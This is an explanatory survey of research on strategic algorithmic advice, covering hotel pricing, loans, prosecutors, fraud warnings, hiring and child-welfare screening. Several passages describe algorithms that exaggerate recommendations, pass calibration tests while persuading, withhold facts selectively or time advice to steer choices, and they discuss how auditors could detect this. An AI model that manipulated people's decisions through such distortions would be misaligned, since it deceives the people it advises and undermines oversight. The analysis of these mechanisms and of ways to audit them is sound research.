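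The four reasoning models had some ability to play the equilibrium. When the prompt included the number of intervals, they named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the four older models almost never did. But telling the models to maximise their own payoff changed very little. A designer who wants a strategic language model may therefore have to ask for specific behaviour, or train for it.

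*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an advisor that learns from rewards. For each true value, the advisor keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message and sends messages with higher estimates more often. The decision-maker always knows the advisor's current rule and responds in the best way. When their objectives differ, the advisor never settles on a rule, not even on Crawford and Sobel's intervals.

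In their simulations, the learning advisor preferred higher decisions. It sent one message for all values above a threshold and revealed the values below it almost exactly, but it constantly inflated its reports, so the meaning of its messages kept changing. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium. In Xu and Dean's game, by contrast, the continual changes make the advice useless. The gain in the simulations depends on the decision-maker keeping up with the changes, and a person who was a few changes behind would misread the messages.

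Calvano and colleagues also find that the advisor learns to exaggerate when both sides have the same objective. The advisor has to experiment to learn, so the decision-maker treats every message with some caution, and the advisor exaggerates to overcome that caution. The loss is small in their main example, where stable advice achieves at least 98% of the possible gain.

### Exaggerated price changes at nine hotels

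Evidence from real decisions is scarce. The most detailed comes from *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023), since published in *Management Science*. It covers almost six million daily price records over about 14 months from nine family-run hotels, each with about 50 rooms, that used the same European pricing company. Every day the company's algorithm recommended a price for each room type and arrival date, and the hotel's manager decided whether to change the current price.

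The company and the managers both wanted the hotels to make money. Although the company charged a fixed fee, it advertised its clients' revenue gains to attract new business. Their objectives differed because changing a price took up a manager's time and attention, whereas the algorithm involved no such effort. The company would want to correct a slightly wrong price, but a busy manager might reasonably leave it alone.

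This gives the company a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the algorithm finds that a room priced at €100 should cost €110. Recommending €112 makes the current price look further off, so the manager is more likely to change it. But a manager who copies the recommendation will charge €2 too much. The best exaggeration for the company balances the gain from more frequent price updates against the loss from larger pricing errors.

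The managers behaved as though changing prices was a burden. They changed a given price about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once a week. When they changed a price, they matched the recommendation exactly in 84% of cases, and in 95% of cases if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. Accepting a recommendation took one click, whereas entering another price meant opening a separate screen.

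The other price changes suggest that managers expected exaggeration. When managers set a price themselves, a 1% change in the recommendation was associated with a price change of only 0.72%, a ratio economists call the pass-through. If managers were only correcting for exaggeration, the algorithm would be exaggerating changes by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.72, or 1.39. However, managers were most likely to make the effort to set a price when they knew something that contradicted the recommendation, so part of the shortfall reflects this private information. After allowing for it, Garcia and colleagues estimate that the algorithm exaggerated changes by a factor of 1.2.

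Managers' prices showed no sign of the separate intervals in Crawford and Sobel's theory and instead rose smoothly with the recommendations, as they would if managers were undoing a steady exaggeration. More extreme advice also had more influence, whereas standard models predict it would have less. The hotels seem closer to an early turn of Xu and Dean's alternating game, staying there because managers tend to copy the recommended prices. Since they do so in most updates, further exaggeration would also hurt the company, which wants good prices.

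By the study's estimates, existing practice reduced the expected losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 percent, compared with never changing a price. Letting the algorithm set all prices would have reduced them by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel. About 80 percent of this gain would come from changing prices more often, about 10 percent from removing the exaggeration from the advice, and another 10 percent from sparing managers the work of processing information. Automated prices that kept the exaggeration would still reduce losses by 4 to 33 percent. The managers' inaction therefore cost these hotels much more than the distorted advice did.

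### How far to trust the hotel estimates

Garcia and colleagues could not observe the ideal price of a room or the algorithm's workings. They wrote a structural model, a set of equations for how the managers and the company behave, and chose the parameter values that best reproduced the patterns in the data. The results depend on those equations being roughly right.

The estimate of the algorithm's exaggeration assumes that managers judged it correctly. Managers who wrongly suspected the algorithm of exaggerating would also have passed on only part of each recommended change. The estimate does not depend entirely on the company choosing its exaggeration optimally, since a version of the model without that requirement gave similar results. But the pass-through of 0.72 comes from the third or so of records where the last price had matched the recommendation, and in the full data it was 0.54.

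The gain from automation also depends closely on one estimate, the algorithm's share of the information that determines the ideal price. An automated price would reflect all the information available to the algorithm and none that only the manager has. In the model, the reduction in losses therefore equals the algorithm's share, so any error in the estimated share would produce an equal error in the gain. At the hotel with the smallest gain, the algorithm had only 4% of the information, but automation still reduced losses because the manager so rarely used the other 96%.

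No hotel in the study switched to automated pricing. Managers regularly told the company about local demand, and they might stop if they no longer set the prices. The percentages refer to losses measured as the squared distance between actual and ideal prices, so a 36% reduction could mean a much smaller rise in profit. The result could also reverse elsewhere. When the researchers made the managers' costs more variable, so that changing a price was often easy, well-informed managers did better than the algorithm.

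### What keeps advice informative

The loan example describes a single exchange between strangers, but repeated dealings can give the bank a strong incentive to be honest. If the officer trusted exact figures, the bank could cut its loss on one loan from 0.01 to zero by understating the safe amount. If the officer found out and from then on listened only to "low" or "high", the bank's average loss on each later loan would rise from 0.01 to 0.041. The bank would therefore gain from the lie only about a third of what it would lose, on average, on each later loan.

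The officer has to be able to find out whether an estimate was honest, and a single default reveals little about that. An officer or an auditor could compare the algorithm's estimates with actual repayments over many cases, but only for applicants who received loans. Individual users may also have little power to punish an advisor. Calvano and colleagues give the example of Airbnb, where so many hosts receive price suggestions that no single host's reaction would change the algorithm. Concern for reputation can itself distort advice. Garcia and colleagues cite research by Camara and Dupuis that found a conservative bias among film reviewers.

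*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which an informed party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose the bank's algorithm can show the officer records that prove the safe amount. If it never did, the officer would lend everyone 0.6. For an applicant who could safely borrow only 0.2, the bank would therefore want to show the proof, which would bring the loan down to 0.3. The officer would then take silence as a sign of a higher safe amount and lend more, giving the bank a reason to show the proof for somewhat higher amounts too. Eventually the officer would take silence as a sign of the highest amount, and the bank would do best to disclose everything. This holds only if the officer knows that the algorithm has the records.

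An advisor can also be credible when comparing options. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants the buyer to choose either one. The buyer will not believe that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains equally from either sale. In the example, this advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and benefits the buyer. A seller who earned slightly more from one product would have a reason to always recommend it.

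A second advisor may also help. If both advisors know the truth, the decision-maker can compare their reports and respond to any disagreement with a decision that neither advisor's designer wants. In theory, this threat can keep both advisors honest, but it becomes fragile if they sometimes make mistakes.

Longer conversations can achieve a little more than a single message. In a scheme by Krishna and Morgan that Wolitzky explains, the bank's algorithm would first report whether the safe amount is above 0.8. If it isn't, a random draw would let the conversation continue with probability 5/9, and the algorithm would then report whether the amount is above 0.6. The risk of being cut off makes the bank willing to admit at the start when the amount is above 0.8. The scheme lowers the officer's average loss only from 0.0308 to 0.0300, which would hardly justify the trouble.

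When some people take advice at face value, it can become more informative for everyone else. Garcia and colleagues compare their hotels to a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which part of the audience is naive in this way. Suppose half of the bank's officers believe whatever figure they see and add their usual 0.1, while the other half know how the bank adjusts its figures. Except for amounts near the ends of the range, the bank's best policy is then to understate every safe amount by 0.2, so for an applicant who can safely borrow 0.5, the algorithm reports 0.3. The wary officers work out the true figure and lend 0.6, which is what they want. The trusting officers lend 0.4, which is less than the bank wants. The bank doesn't understate further because it would lose more on the trusting officers than it could gain on the wary ones.

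If fewer officers trust the bank's advice, the bank exaggerates more, and the officers who still trust it make larger mistakes. Warning only some users about an advisor's aims could therefore harm the rest. The hotel managers were not naive, but copying the advice saved them effort and restrained the company in the same way that trusting officers restrain the bank.

People also do not always correct for a consistent bias in advice, even with practice. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets (2025)* reports an experiment in which participants competed in a market and received recommendations about how much to produce. They followed the recommendations at first and adjusted as they learned how the market worked. But when the algorithm recommended that each of them produce less than the competitive level, they kept producing too little and earned higher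 profits than competition would normally allow. They had little reason to resist advice that raised their profits, although customers in a real market would have paid higher prices.

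## Choosing what to disclose and what to withhold

The bank in the loan example would do best to commit to always reporting the exact safe amount. The officer will add $100,000 to whatever amount seems safe, so a vague message would add errors to a loan that is already too large. In yes-or-no decisions, however, a designer who can commit to a rule often gains by disclosing only part of the truth.

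### A prosecutor who must report every result

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the full result.

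The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30 who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent. Each of these 60 people is guilty with probability exactly 0.5. The judge convicts them all, despite knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

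The judge makes no mistake in reasoning. Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors average out to the prior, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Within this constraint, the prosecutor gets the most convictions by ensuring that everyone acquitted is innocent and that the evidence against everyone else is just strong enough for the judge to convict. The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would be right in 70 cases out of 100, and after the investigation the judge correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, which is also 70.

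The result depends on commitment. A prosecutor who could report anything would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would ignore the reports and acquit everyone, as in cheap talk between parties whose objectives are too far apart. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender does at least as well with commitment as with any other form of communication, so no way of informing the judge could get this prosecutor more than 60 convictions.

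In cheap talk, advice becomes more precise as objectives converge, but with commitment it can become less precise. A judge willing to convict at a 0.4 probability of guilt is closer to the prosecutor's wishes than one who requires 0.9, but receives worse evidence. The prosecutor can mix 45 innocent people with the 30 guilty and get the first judge to convict all 75, while the second judge would convict only about 3 innocent people along with the 30 guilty.

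### Whether the judge can trust the rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several settings where commitment is realistic. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A school can commit to a coarse grading policy that hides differences between students. An algorithm seems well suited to commitment because its code applies the same rule to every case, but the designer can change the code at any time, and the decision-maker usually sees neither the old code nor the new.

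*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies partial commitment, in which the sender follows the announced rule only with some probability and otherwise chooses the message freely. The receiver cannot tell whether a message came from the rule or from the sender's choice. Suppose the prosecutor in the example can break the rule in 10% of cases, and calls the defendant guilty in all of them. The prosecutor then calls 64 of every 100 defendants guilty, of whom 30 are. That is a share of 0.47, so a judge who knows about the breaches acquits everyone.

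The prosecutor can solve this problem by announcing a slightly stricter investigation, and will get 60 convictions again. But if breaches happen in more than 3 cases in 7, fewer than half of the incriminated people will be guilty even if the investigation is perfect in all the other cases, and persuasion fails completely.

A judge who does not know about the breaches convicts 64 people instead of 60. An auditor who only counted reports would need several hundred cases to notice the difference. If the advisor is an algorithm, the auditor could instead run its code on old cases and compare the results with the announced rule, as long as the designer hands over the code actually in use.

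### A person who underreacts to evidence

The judge in this example updates correctly. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, consider someone who moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior:

belief acted on = prior + weight × (correct posterior − prior)

The running example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. A merchant who sees a warning can ship the order or first ask for extra verification. The marketplace also cares about its reputation with buyers, so it wants more verification than the merchant does.

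Suppose a quarter of orders are fraudulent, and a merchant asks for verification when the probability of fraud seems to be at least 0.60. For a merchant who updates correctly, a warning has to mean a probability of 0.60. For one who gives new evidence a weight of 0.70, it has to mean more:

posterior needed = prior + (threshold − prior) ÷ weight = 0.25 + 0.35 ÷ 0.70 = 0.75

The marketplace can send such warnings on at most about 42% of orders (0.25 ÷ 0.60) if the merchant updates correctly, and on at most one third (0.25 ÷ 0.75) if the merchant underreacts. Each limit is the prior divided by the posterior needed. If the merchant gives new evidence a weight below about 0.47, no warning can persuade them, because even conclusive proof of fraud would leave their belief under 0.60.

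Underreaction therefore has the same effect as a stricter threshold, and it can protect the merchant. Suppose a needless verification costs the merchant $30 and shipping a fraudulent order costs $20, which gives the threshold of 0.60. Out of 1,200 orders, 300 are fraudulent:

| Warnings | Fraudulent orders flagged | Good orders flagged | Merchant's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $6,000 |
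| Best for the marketplace, merchant updates correctly | 300 | 200 | $6,000 |
| Best for the marketplace, merchant's weight is 0.70 | 300 | 100 | $3,000 |
| Only on fraudulent orders | 300 | 0 | $0 |

Pan and colleagues show that, in their model, persuasion never leaves the person worse off than having no information. People who underreact change their decisions too rarely, so a warning strong enough to move them would also have moved someone who reasoned correctly. The guarantee does not extend to overreaction. A merchant with a weight of 1.4 would act on warnings that were right only half the time, and would lose $9,000. The guarantee also compares persuasion only with having no information, not with complete honesty, which would remove the loss in this example.

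### Learning how much a person underreacts

The marketplace has to learn each merchant's weight from the merchant's reactions. *Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how to test whether a weight is above or below a chosen value, using a signal that would leave a person with exactly that weight undecided. To test for a weight of 0.70, the marketplace would send warnings that are right 75% of the time. A merchant who then asks for verification has a weight of at least 0.70, and one who ships the order has a weight of at most 0.70. The test needs only one such warning, which in this example takes three orders on average to come up. The marketplace can then repeat the test at other values to narrow the weight down.

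The test works only if the designer knows the person's threshold. As with the mistaken and the lenient loan officer, a merchant who updates correctly but acts only above 0.75 could give the same responses. So the test can measure a bias only after the designer has ruled out a difference in values.

Chen and colleagues only want to measure the weight, but the marketplace in Pan and colleagues' model also wants its warnings to work while it is learning. Binary search, the obvious method, tries the middle of the remaining range each time, so many of its warnings will be too weak. A warning that is too unreliable achieves nothing, whereas one that is more reliable than necessary still works, and the marketplace gives up only the chance to send a few more. Similarly, a shop that sets a price slightly too low loses a little revenue, but if the price is slightly too high, it loses the sale.

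Pan and colleagues' algorithm therefore approaches the true weight from below, where the merchant still follows warnings. It starts from the lowest weight at which persuasion is possible and raises its guess in equal steps until the merchant ignores a warning. Then it returns to the last guess that worked and continues with a smaller step, the square of the previous one, so the step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. If the true weight is 0.70, the algorithm starts at 0.47, and its first two increases, to 0.97 and 0.72, are too high. Steps of 1/16 then take it from 0.47 to 0.65 without the merchant ignoring a warning.

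This method can take more trials than binary search, but it loses less influence while learning. With a million orders, six rounds of shrinking steps are enough, and the merchant ignores at most one warning in each round. Binary search needs about 20 trials to reach the same precision, and the merchant could ignore the warning in any of them. The total loss from learning grows in proportion to log log T, where T is the number of orders, compared with log T for binary search. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better rate.

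This learning costs the merchant money. In the example, the first guess that works is about 0.53, which requires warnings that are right about 91% of the time. Out of 1,200 orders, the marketplace then flags about 29 good ones, and the merchant loses roughly $900. As the guess rises toward 0.70, the marketplace adds false alarms until the merchant is close to ignoring the warnings, and the loss rises to nearly $3,000.

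In the model, the marketplace announces every new rule before using it. But a real marketplace that displayed only "high fraud risk" could lower the standard for that label without telling anyone, and merchants would keep trusting it based on its past reliability. They could count how many flagged orders turned out to be fraudulent, but this would help only if the rule stayed the same for long enough.

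### Recommendations that are costly to defy

A designer who shares the decision-maker's aims can also have reason to withhold advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who treats a recommendation as the default and suffers more from an error if they made it by departing from that default. For example, a judge who releases someone the algorithm recommended jailing may face public anger if that person reoffends, and a doctor who skips a recommended test may face a lawsuit. The added harm may also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure both against what the algorithm recommended. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a different objective from the designer's, but a feeling the doctor would reject on reflection is a bias.

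After a recommendation to jail, the judge's threshold becomes:

threshold = cost of needless jailing ÷ (cost of needless jailing + cost of wrongful release + extra blame)

If all three costs are equal, the recommendation lowers the threshold from one half to one third. A judge who puts the risk at 0.4 after considering everything, including the algorithm's output, will now jail a defendant they would otherwise have released. The judge's private information has less effect on the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess show that in some situations giving any recommendation is worse than giving none.

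Their remedies are to make the distorting recommendation less often and to add a neutral option. In one of their examples, the judge and the algorithm each have a private measure of risk, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant offends if the two add up to 1 or more. Suppose both kinds of error are equally costly, and compare a judge who ignores blame with one who fears it so much that they never release anyone against a recommendation to jail. Both know the algorithm's rule. Their shares of wrong decisions are:

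| Algorithm's advice | Judge who ignores blame | Judge who fears blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Jail the riskiest half, release the rest | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Jail the riskiest third, release the rest | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| Jail the riskiest fifth, no recommendation for the next two fifths, release the rest | 9% | 10% |

The neutral option helps both judges because three possible messages carry more information than two. It helps the fearful judge more because it also lets that judge use private information in the middle cases.

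A displayed risk score can also act as a recommendation. For example, a doctor may read a high score as an instruction to test. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding scores close to the threshold can then improve decisions, even though it removes information. Withholding them would only harm the decisions of someone who sees no extra downside in going against a recommendation. A hospital could check such a policy fairly easily if the designer published the range of hidden scores and kept a record of them.

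### How people respond to a recommendation or to none

In the later paper *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess classify responses by what a manager would do with the same applicant after a recommendation to hire, a recommendation not to hire, and no recommendation.

- **Ignore:** the manager makes the same decision in all three.
- **Comply:** the manager follows whichever recommendation appears.
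- **Defy:** the manager does the opposite of whichever recommendation appears.
- **Change:** the manager makes one decision without a recommendation and the opposite one after any recommendation.

They assume that nobody defies or changes, since both responses make little sense when the advice is reasonable. A recommendation then matters only if the manager follows it and would otherwise have decided differently, so the designer should fit the advice to those cases. An algorithm that predicts well across all applicants may be most accurate on those the manager would have judged correctly anyway, where its accuracy doesn't improve decisions.

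An online experiment tested this idea with 1,083 people, who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants and could earn a $2 bonus for a correct decision. Participants saw which role an applicant wanted, but the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Every engineering applicant was good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Participants could see how role and type together determined quality, and which recommendation the algorithm gave for each type.

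| Advice | Recommended hiring | No recommendation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | All types | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | – | 76.2% |
| Triage | D, E | B, C | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | D | B, C | 80.1% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | – | 81.6% |

The predictive algorithm made the best decision possible from the personality type alone. The complementary algorithm differed only in recommending against type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, but only because of the engineers among them, and participants already knew that engineers were good. Recommending against type E gave participants better advice about sales and communications, and they often overrode it for engineers. The change raised the share of correct decisions by 5.4 percentage points.

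The evidence on withholding recommendations is mixed. Withholding them for types B and C improved on the predictive algorithm by 2.6 points. The same change to the complementary algorithm led to a small drop that was not statistically significant. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with complementary triage, making only one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants decided less consistently when they had no recommendation, so the policy relied on more consistent judgment than they had. They also faced no public blame for overriding the advice, which is the blame that withholding it is meant to avoid.

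The participants could check the algorithm's rule because it fit in a five-line table. A bank or a court could publish an equally simple rule, though it would probably have to give up some accuracy.

### Advising only when it is likely to help

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) use an algorithm that uses a person's own judgment to decide whether to offer advice. In an earlier experiment, people made a prediction, always saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own. The first prediction was already at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases, which gave Noti and Chen a reason to withhold advice sometimes.

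Noti and Chen trained a model on 6,250 earlier predictions to predict when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person. They asked 1,096 online participants to each predict whether 50 defendants would break the terms of their release. The model showed participants the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases. The average error, measured as the gap between the predicted probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, was 38 percentage points with this selective advice, compared with 42 when people always saw the estimate, 44 when they never did, and about 40 for the algorithm alone.

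On another measure, which penalises large errors more heavily, selective advice did only slightly better than constant advice, and the algorithm alone did better than both. With selective advice, people wrongly predicted a violation for 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, down from 38% with constant advice, but they missed 51% of those who broke them, up from 42%. A court that worries mainly about missed violations might prefer constant advice.

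People accepted the selective advice 74% of the time and constant advice only 31% of the time. Better timing explains little of this difference, because people who received advice at random moments accepted it 68% of the time. People seem to take advice more seriously when it is rare. That would help a well-meaning designer, but also one whose system gives advice only when the person is about to make a choice the designer dislikes. Such a system could push decisions in one direction even if every estimate it gave were accurate.

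An auditor could check for this by examining the cases where the algorithm gave no advice. If it withheld advice mostly when people erred in the designer's favour, the selection would be suspect. Noti and Chen make the audit easier by separating the risk algorithm, whose only task is to be accurate, from the model that decides when to show the risk estimate. An auditor can then test each part independently.

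### Strategic predictions that pass a calibration test

A common test of a prediction algorithm is calibration, or whether events happen as often as it predicts. An algorithm can pass this test and still be designed to persuade. The prosecutor's investigation assigns one group of defendants a probability of guilt of 0.5 and the rest a probability of zero. Half of the first group and none of the second are guilty, so the investigation is perfectly calibrated.

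Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out how a designer would use a small permitted calibration error when the decision-maker takes every prediction at face value. If no error is permitted, the problem reduces to Kamenica and Gentzkow's. Otherwise, in the main case they study, the designer's best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is perfectly calibrated in between.

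Even a small error allowance can be valuable to the prosecutor. If the regulator permits an average error of 0.02, the prosecutor can assign a 0.5 probability of guilt to 64 out of 100 defendants, of whom only 30 are guilty. The true share is about 0.47, so the error is about 0.03 in 64% of cases, which averages to 0.02 across all cases. Each percentage point of permitted error allows two more convictions per 100 defendants.

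Feng and Tang note that neural networks trained without any such motive often show the same pattern of exaggeration at both ends, so an auditor who finds it can't tell whether it is strategic. Calibration tests also don't reveal what a designer has withheld. Training an independent model on the same data would be a better check. If that model can separate the innocent from the guilty among defendants who all received 0.5, the designer has probably discarded useful information, either on purpose or through poor design.

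### Facts chosen for the reader

An algorithm can also point to the most relevant facts in a file without giving a prediction. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) argues that this makes the advice easier to trust, because the reader can look up every highlighted fact.

The effect of highlighting depends on how the reader interprets the selection. Guo and Spiess compare a sophisticated reader, who considers why the algorithm chose these facts and left out others, with a naive one, who takes each fact at face value and fills in the rest from experience. Suppose an algorithm mentions an applicant's work history only when it contains a gap. If the history isn't mentioned, a sophisticated manager concludes that there is no gap, while a naive manager assumes an average history. A selection designed for sophisticated readers can work arbitrarily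 badly for naive ones, and the best such selection is often too hard to compute. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

In a test with simulated readers and data on roughly 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the readers' losses by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 features other than the price. More information can hurt a naive reader, because a true but unusual fact may suggest something false about the rest of the home.

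In Guo and Spiess's main model, the designer and the reader share the same aims. If their aims differ, the algorithm could highlight only the true facts that favour the designer's preferred decision. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that this leaves room for deception. Checking the highlighted facts would not expose it, because the problem is the facts left out. An auditor would have to give people complete files, some with the highlights and some without, and see whether the highlights consistently moved decisions in one direction.

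### Options chosen for different people

Algorithms that suggest films or driving routes shorten a long list and let the user choose from what remains. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an algorithm can help more if its preferences differ from the user's.

In one example, Alice has three routes. The first is the best for her, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second for the best. A map application that ranked the routes by her true preferences would show her the first two, and she would still choose wrongly 10% of the time. An application that mistakenly ranked the third route above the second would show her the first and third. She never confuses those, so she would always choose correctly.

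The same shortlist can harm someone else. Suppose one traveller in 20 truly prefers the second route and always recognises it, while the other 19 are like Alice. Showing everyone only the first and third routes raises the share who get their best route from 90.5% to 95%, but the traveller who prefers the second route can no longer choose it. Song and colleagues say that an algorithm achieves "uplift" only if it leaves every type of user better off than they would be choosing alone. They show that maximising total benefit never requires randomised shortlists, but achieving uplift sometimes does.

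Song and colleagues give efficient ways to check whether an algorithm achieves uplift, but these require knowing what each type of user wants. In practice, a company could show a random group of users the full list and later compare their satisfaction with that of other users, separately for users with different tastes. A button that shows every option would also let users see what the algorithm left out, but it would bring back Alice's tempting second route.

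## Whether the human or the algorithm should decide

The decision-maker may still make a choice the designer thinks is wrong, however carefully the designer chooses what to show. The other option is to change who makes the final decision, in every case or only in some. Researchers have studied when a designer should leave the decision to a person, when a decision-maker should leave it to the advisor, and when a machine should let a person overrule it. Their answers differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about who knows what and whose losses count.

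### When a designer should leave a decision to a person

Xu's social worker knows things about a report of child maltreatment that the algorithm does not, but finds investigations a burden. Suppose the agency considers a needless investigation and a missed case equally bad, so it wants as many correct decisions as possible and its threshold for investigating is 0.5. The worker's threshold is 0.7, and the algorithm estimates the probability of maltreatment in a particular report at 0.6.

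If the agency acts on the prediction, it investigates and is right 60% of the time. Suppose the worker has spoken to the caller and formed an impression that is right 80% of the time. An alarming impression raises the probability that investigating is right to 86%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 27%. The worker investigates after the first and not after the second, as the agency would have with the same information, and is right 80% of the time.

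A worker whose impressions are right only 60% of the time is much less useful. Even an alarming impression raises the probability only to 0.69, just short of the worker's threshold, so this worker never investigates and makes the right decision 40% of the time.

Xu proves that delegation strictly benefits the designer if and only if the person's private signal can move the posterior across both thresholds. One possible signal must leave it above the higher threshold and the other must leave it below the lower one. At a prediction of 0.6, this takes a worker whose impressions are right at least 61% of the time. The same calculation gives the share of correct decisions at other predictions:

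| Prediction | Agency decides | Worker with 80% accurate impressions decides | Worker with 60% accurate impressions decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

At a prediction of 0.95, neither worker ever hears anything reassuring enough to drop the case, so it makes no difference who decides. At 0.85, a reassuring impression lowers the better-informed worker's estimate to 0.59, and the worker drops a report that the agency would still want to investigate. With this worker, the agency should delegate reports with predictions between about 0.37 and 0.80 and decide for itself between 0.80 and 0.90. Allegheny County's automatic acceptance of high-scoring reports roughly follows this pattern. Requiring a person to decide every case would leave the agency 5 percentage points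 worse off at a prediction of 0.85.

A little private information can be worse than none. At a prediction of 0.75, a worker with no private information would investigate every time and be right 75% of the time. A worker whose impressions are 60% accurate is right only 60% of the time, because a reassuring impression lowers the probability to 0.67, at which the worker drops the case but the agency would still investigate. Any accuracy between about 56% and 75% gives worse results than no private information, so training that slightly improved a poor judge of callers could make the agency's results worse. This happens only if the agency has to delegate. Xu shows that better private information never hurts a designer who can choose, case by case, whether to delegate.

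The rule assumes that the worker combines the prediction and the impression correctly. The radiologists did not do this when they gave an algorithm's evidence a quarter of its proper weight. The rule also requires the agency to know how good the worker's impressions are. An agency could find out by having workers record a judgment on a sample of reports before they see the score, as long as it later learns what happened to the children.

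Sometimes the person chooses which cases to hand to the algorithm. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) show that the team can then perform arbitrarily better with an algorithm designed for this arrangement than with the algorithm that performs best alone. Accuracy on cases the person will keep doesn't help the team, so the designer should give it up wherever that improves the algorithm on the cases the person will hand over. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general, but they give efficient methods for several broad classes of problem.

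### Why the most accurate prediction can be the wrong one to show

Suppose half of all reports involve maltreatment. With no algorithm, the worker with 80% accurate impressions follows them and is right 80% of the time. The agency then introduces an algorithm that sorts the reports into two equal groups, with maltreatment probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In the 0.7 group, the worker still follows the impressions and is right 80% of the time. In the 0.3 group, an alarming impression raises the probability only to 0.63, so the worker never investigates and is right 70% of the time, which lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 75%. The agency would also be right 70% of the time in the 0.3 group if it decided those cases itself.

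The prediction is correct and the worker uses it correctly, but it makes the worker stop acting on private information that the agency would have wanted to use.

Xu's solution is to give full information about one outcome and limited information about the other. Suppose a better algorithm gives 31 of every 100 reports a probability of 0.95 and the other 69 a probability of 0.3. If the agency shows these predictions, about 78% of decisions are right, still fewer than with no algorithm. The best rule moves 8 of the 31 high-risk reports, chosen at random, into the lower group. The remaining 23 keep their probability of 0.95, but the probability in the lower group rises to 0.37, just enough for an alarming impression to raise the worker's estimate to 0.7. The worker then starts using the impressions again, and about 83% of decisions are right.

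For every 100 reports, missed cases fall from about 21 to about 6, while needless investigations rise from about 2 to about 11. Total errors fall from about 22 to about 17.

Even so, few agencies could defend the rule in public. It deliberately mixes 8 reports that the algorithm rates as almost certain maltreatment into a low-risk group, and the worker will miss one or two of those children. The agency also could not get the same result by accepting all 31 high-risk reports itself and passing on the rest without a score, because a worker who knew the policy would infer that any report passed on had scored 0.3.

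A more honest solution is to reduce the difference in objectives. If the agency made investigations less burdensome, say by hiring more staff, and the worker's threshold fell to 0.6, the worker would investigate a report with a prediction of 0.3 if their own impression of it was alarming. The agency could then show every prediction truthfully, and about 85% of decisions would be right.

### When a decision-maker should hand over to the advisor

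The loan officer in the cheap talk example has the opposite problem, because only the advisor, the bank's algorithm, has the information about how much an applicant can safely borrow. The officer wants to lend $100,000 more than that amount. If the officer keeps the decision, the algorithm can credibly send only two vague messages, and the officer's average loss is 0.031. If the officer lets the algorithm decide, every loan equals the safe amount, which is $100,000 less than the officer would like. Measured in millions of dollars, that gap is 0.1, and the loss is its square, 0.010.

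Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a decision-maker does better to delegate to a better-informed advisor than to listen to one, unless the difference in objectives is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the loan example, the officer's average loss from listening to N messages when the gap is d is:

loss = 1 ÷ (12 × N²) + d² × (N² − 1) ÷ 3

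With two messages, this loss is 1/48 + d², which is more than the d² that the officer loses by delegating. With more than two messages, the second term alone exceeds d². So whenever the algorithm's advice is informative, the officer would do better to let the algorithm decide.

At gaps of 0.25 or more, where the advice is useless, an officer who keeps control loses 0.083 on average, regardless of the size of the gap. The average loss from delegating rises with the gap, passing 0.083 at a gap of about 0.29 and reaching 0.090 at a gap of 0.3.

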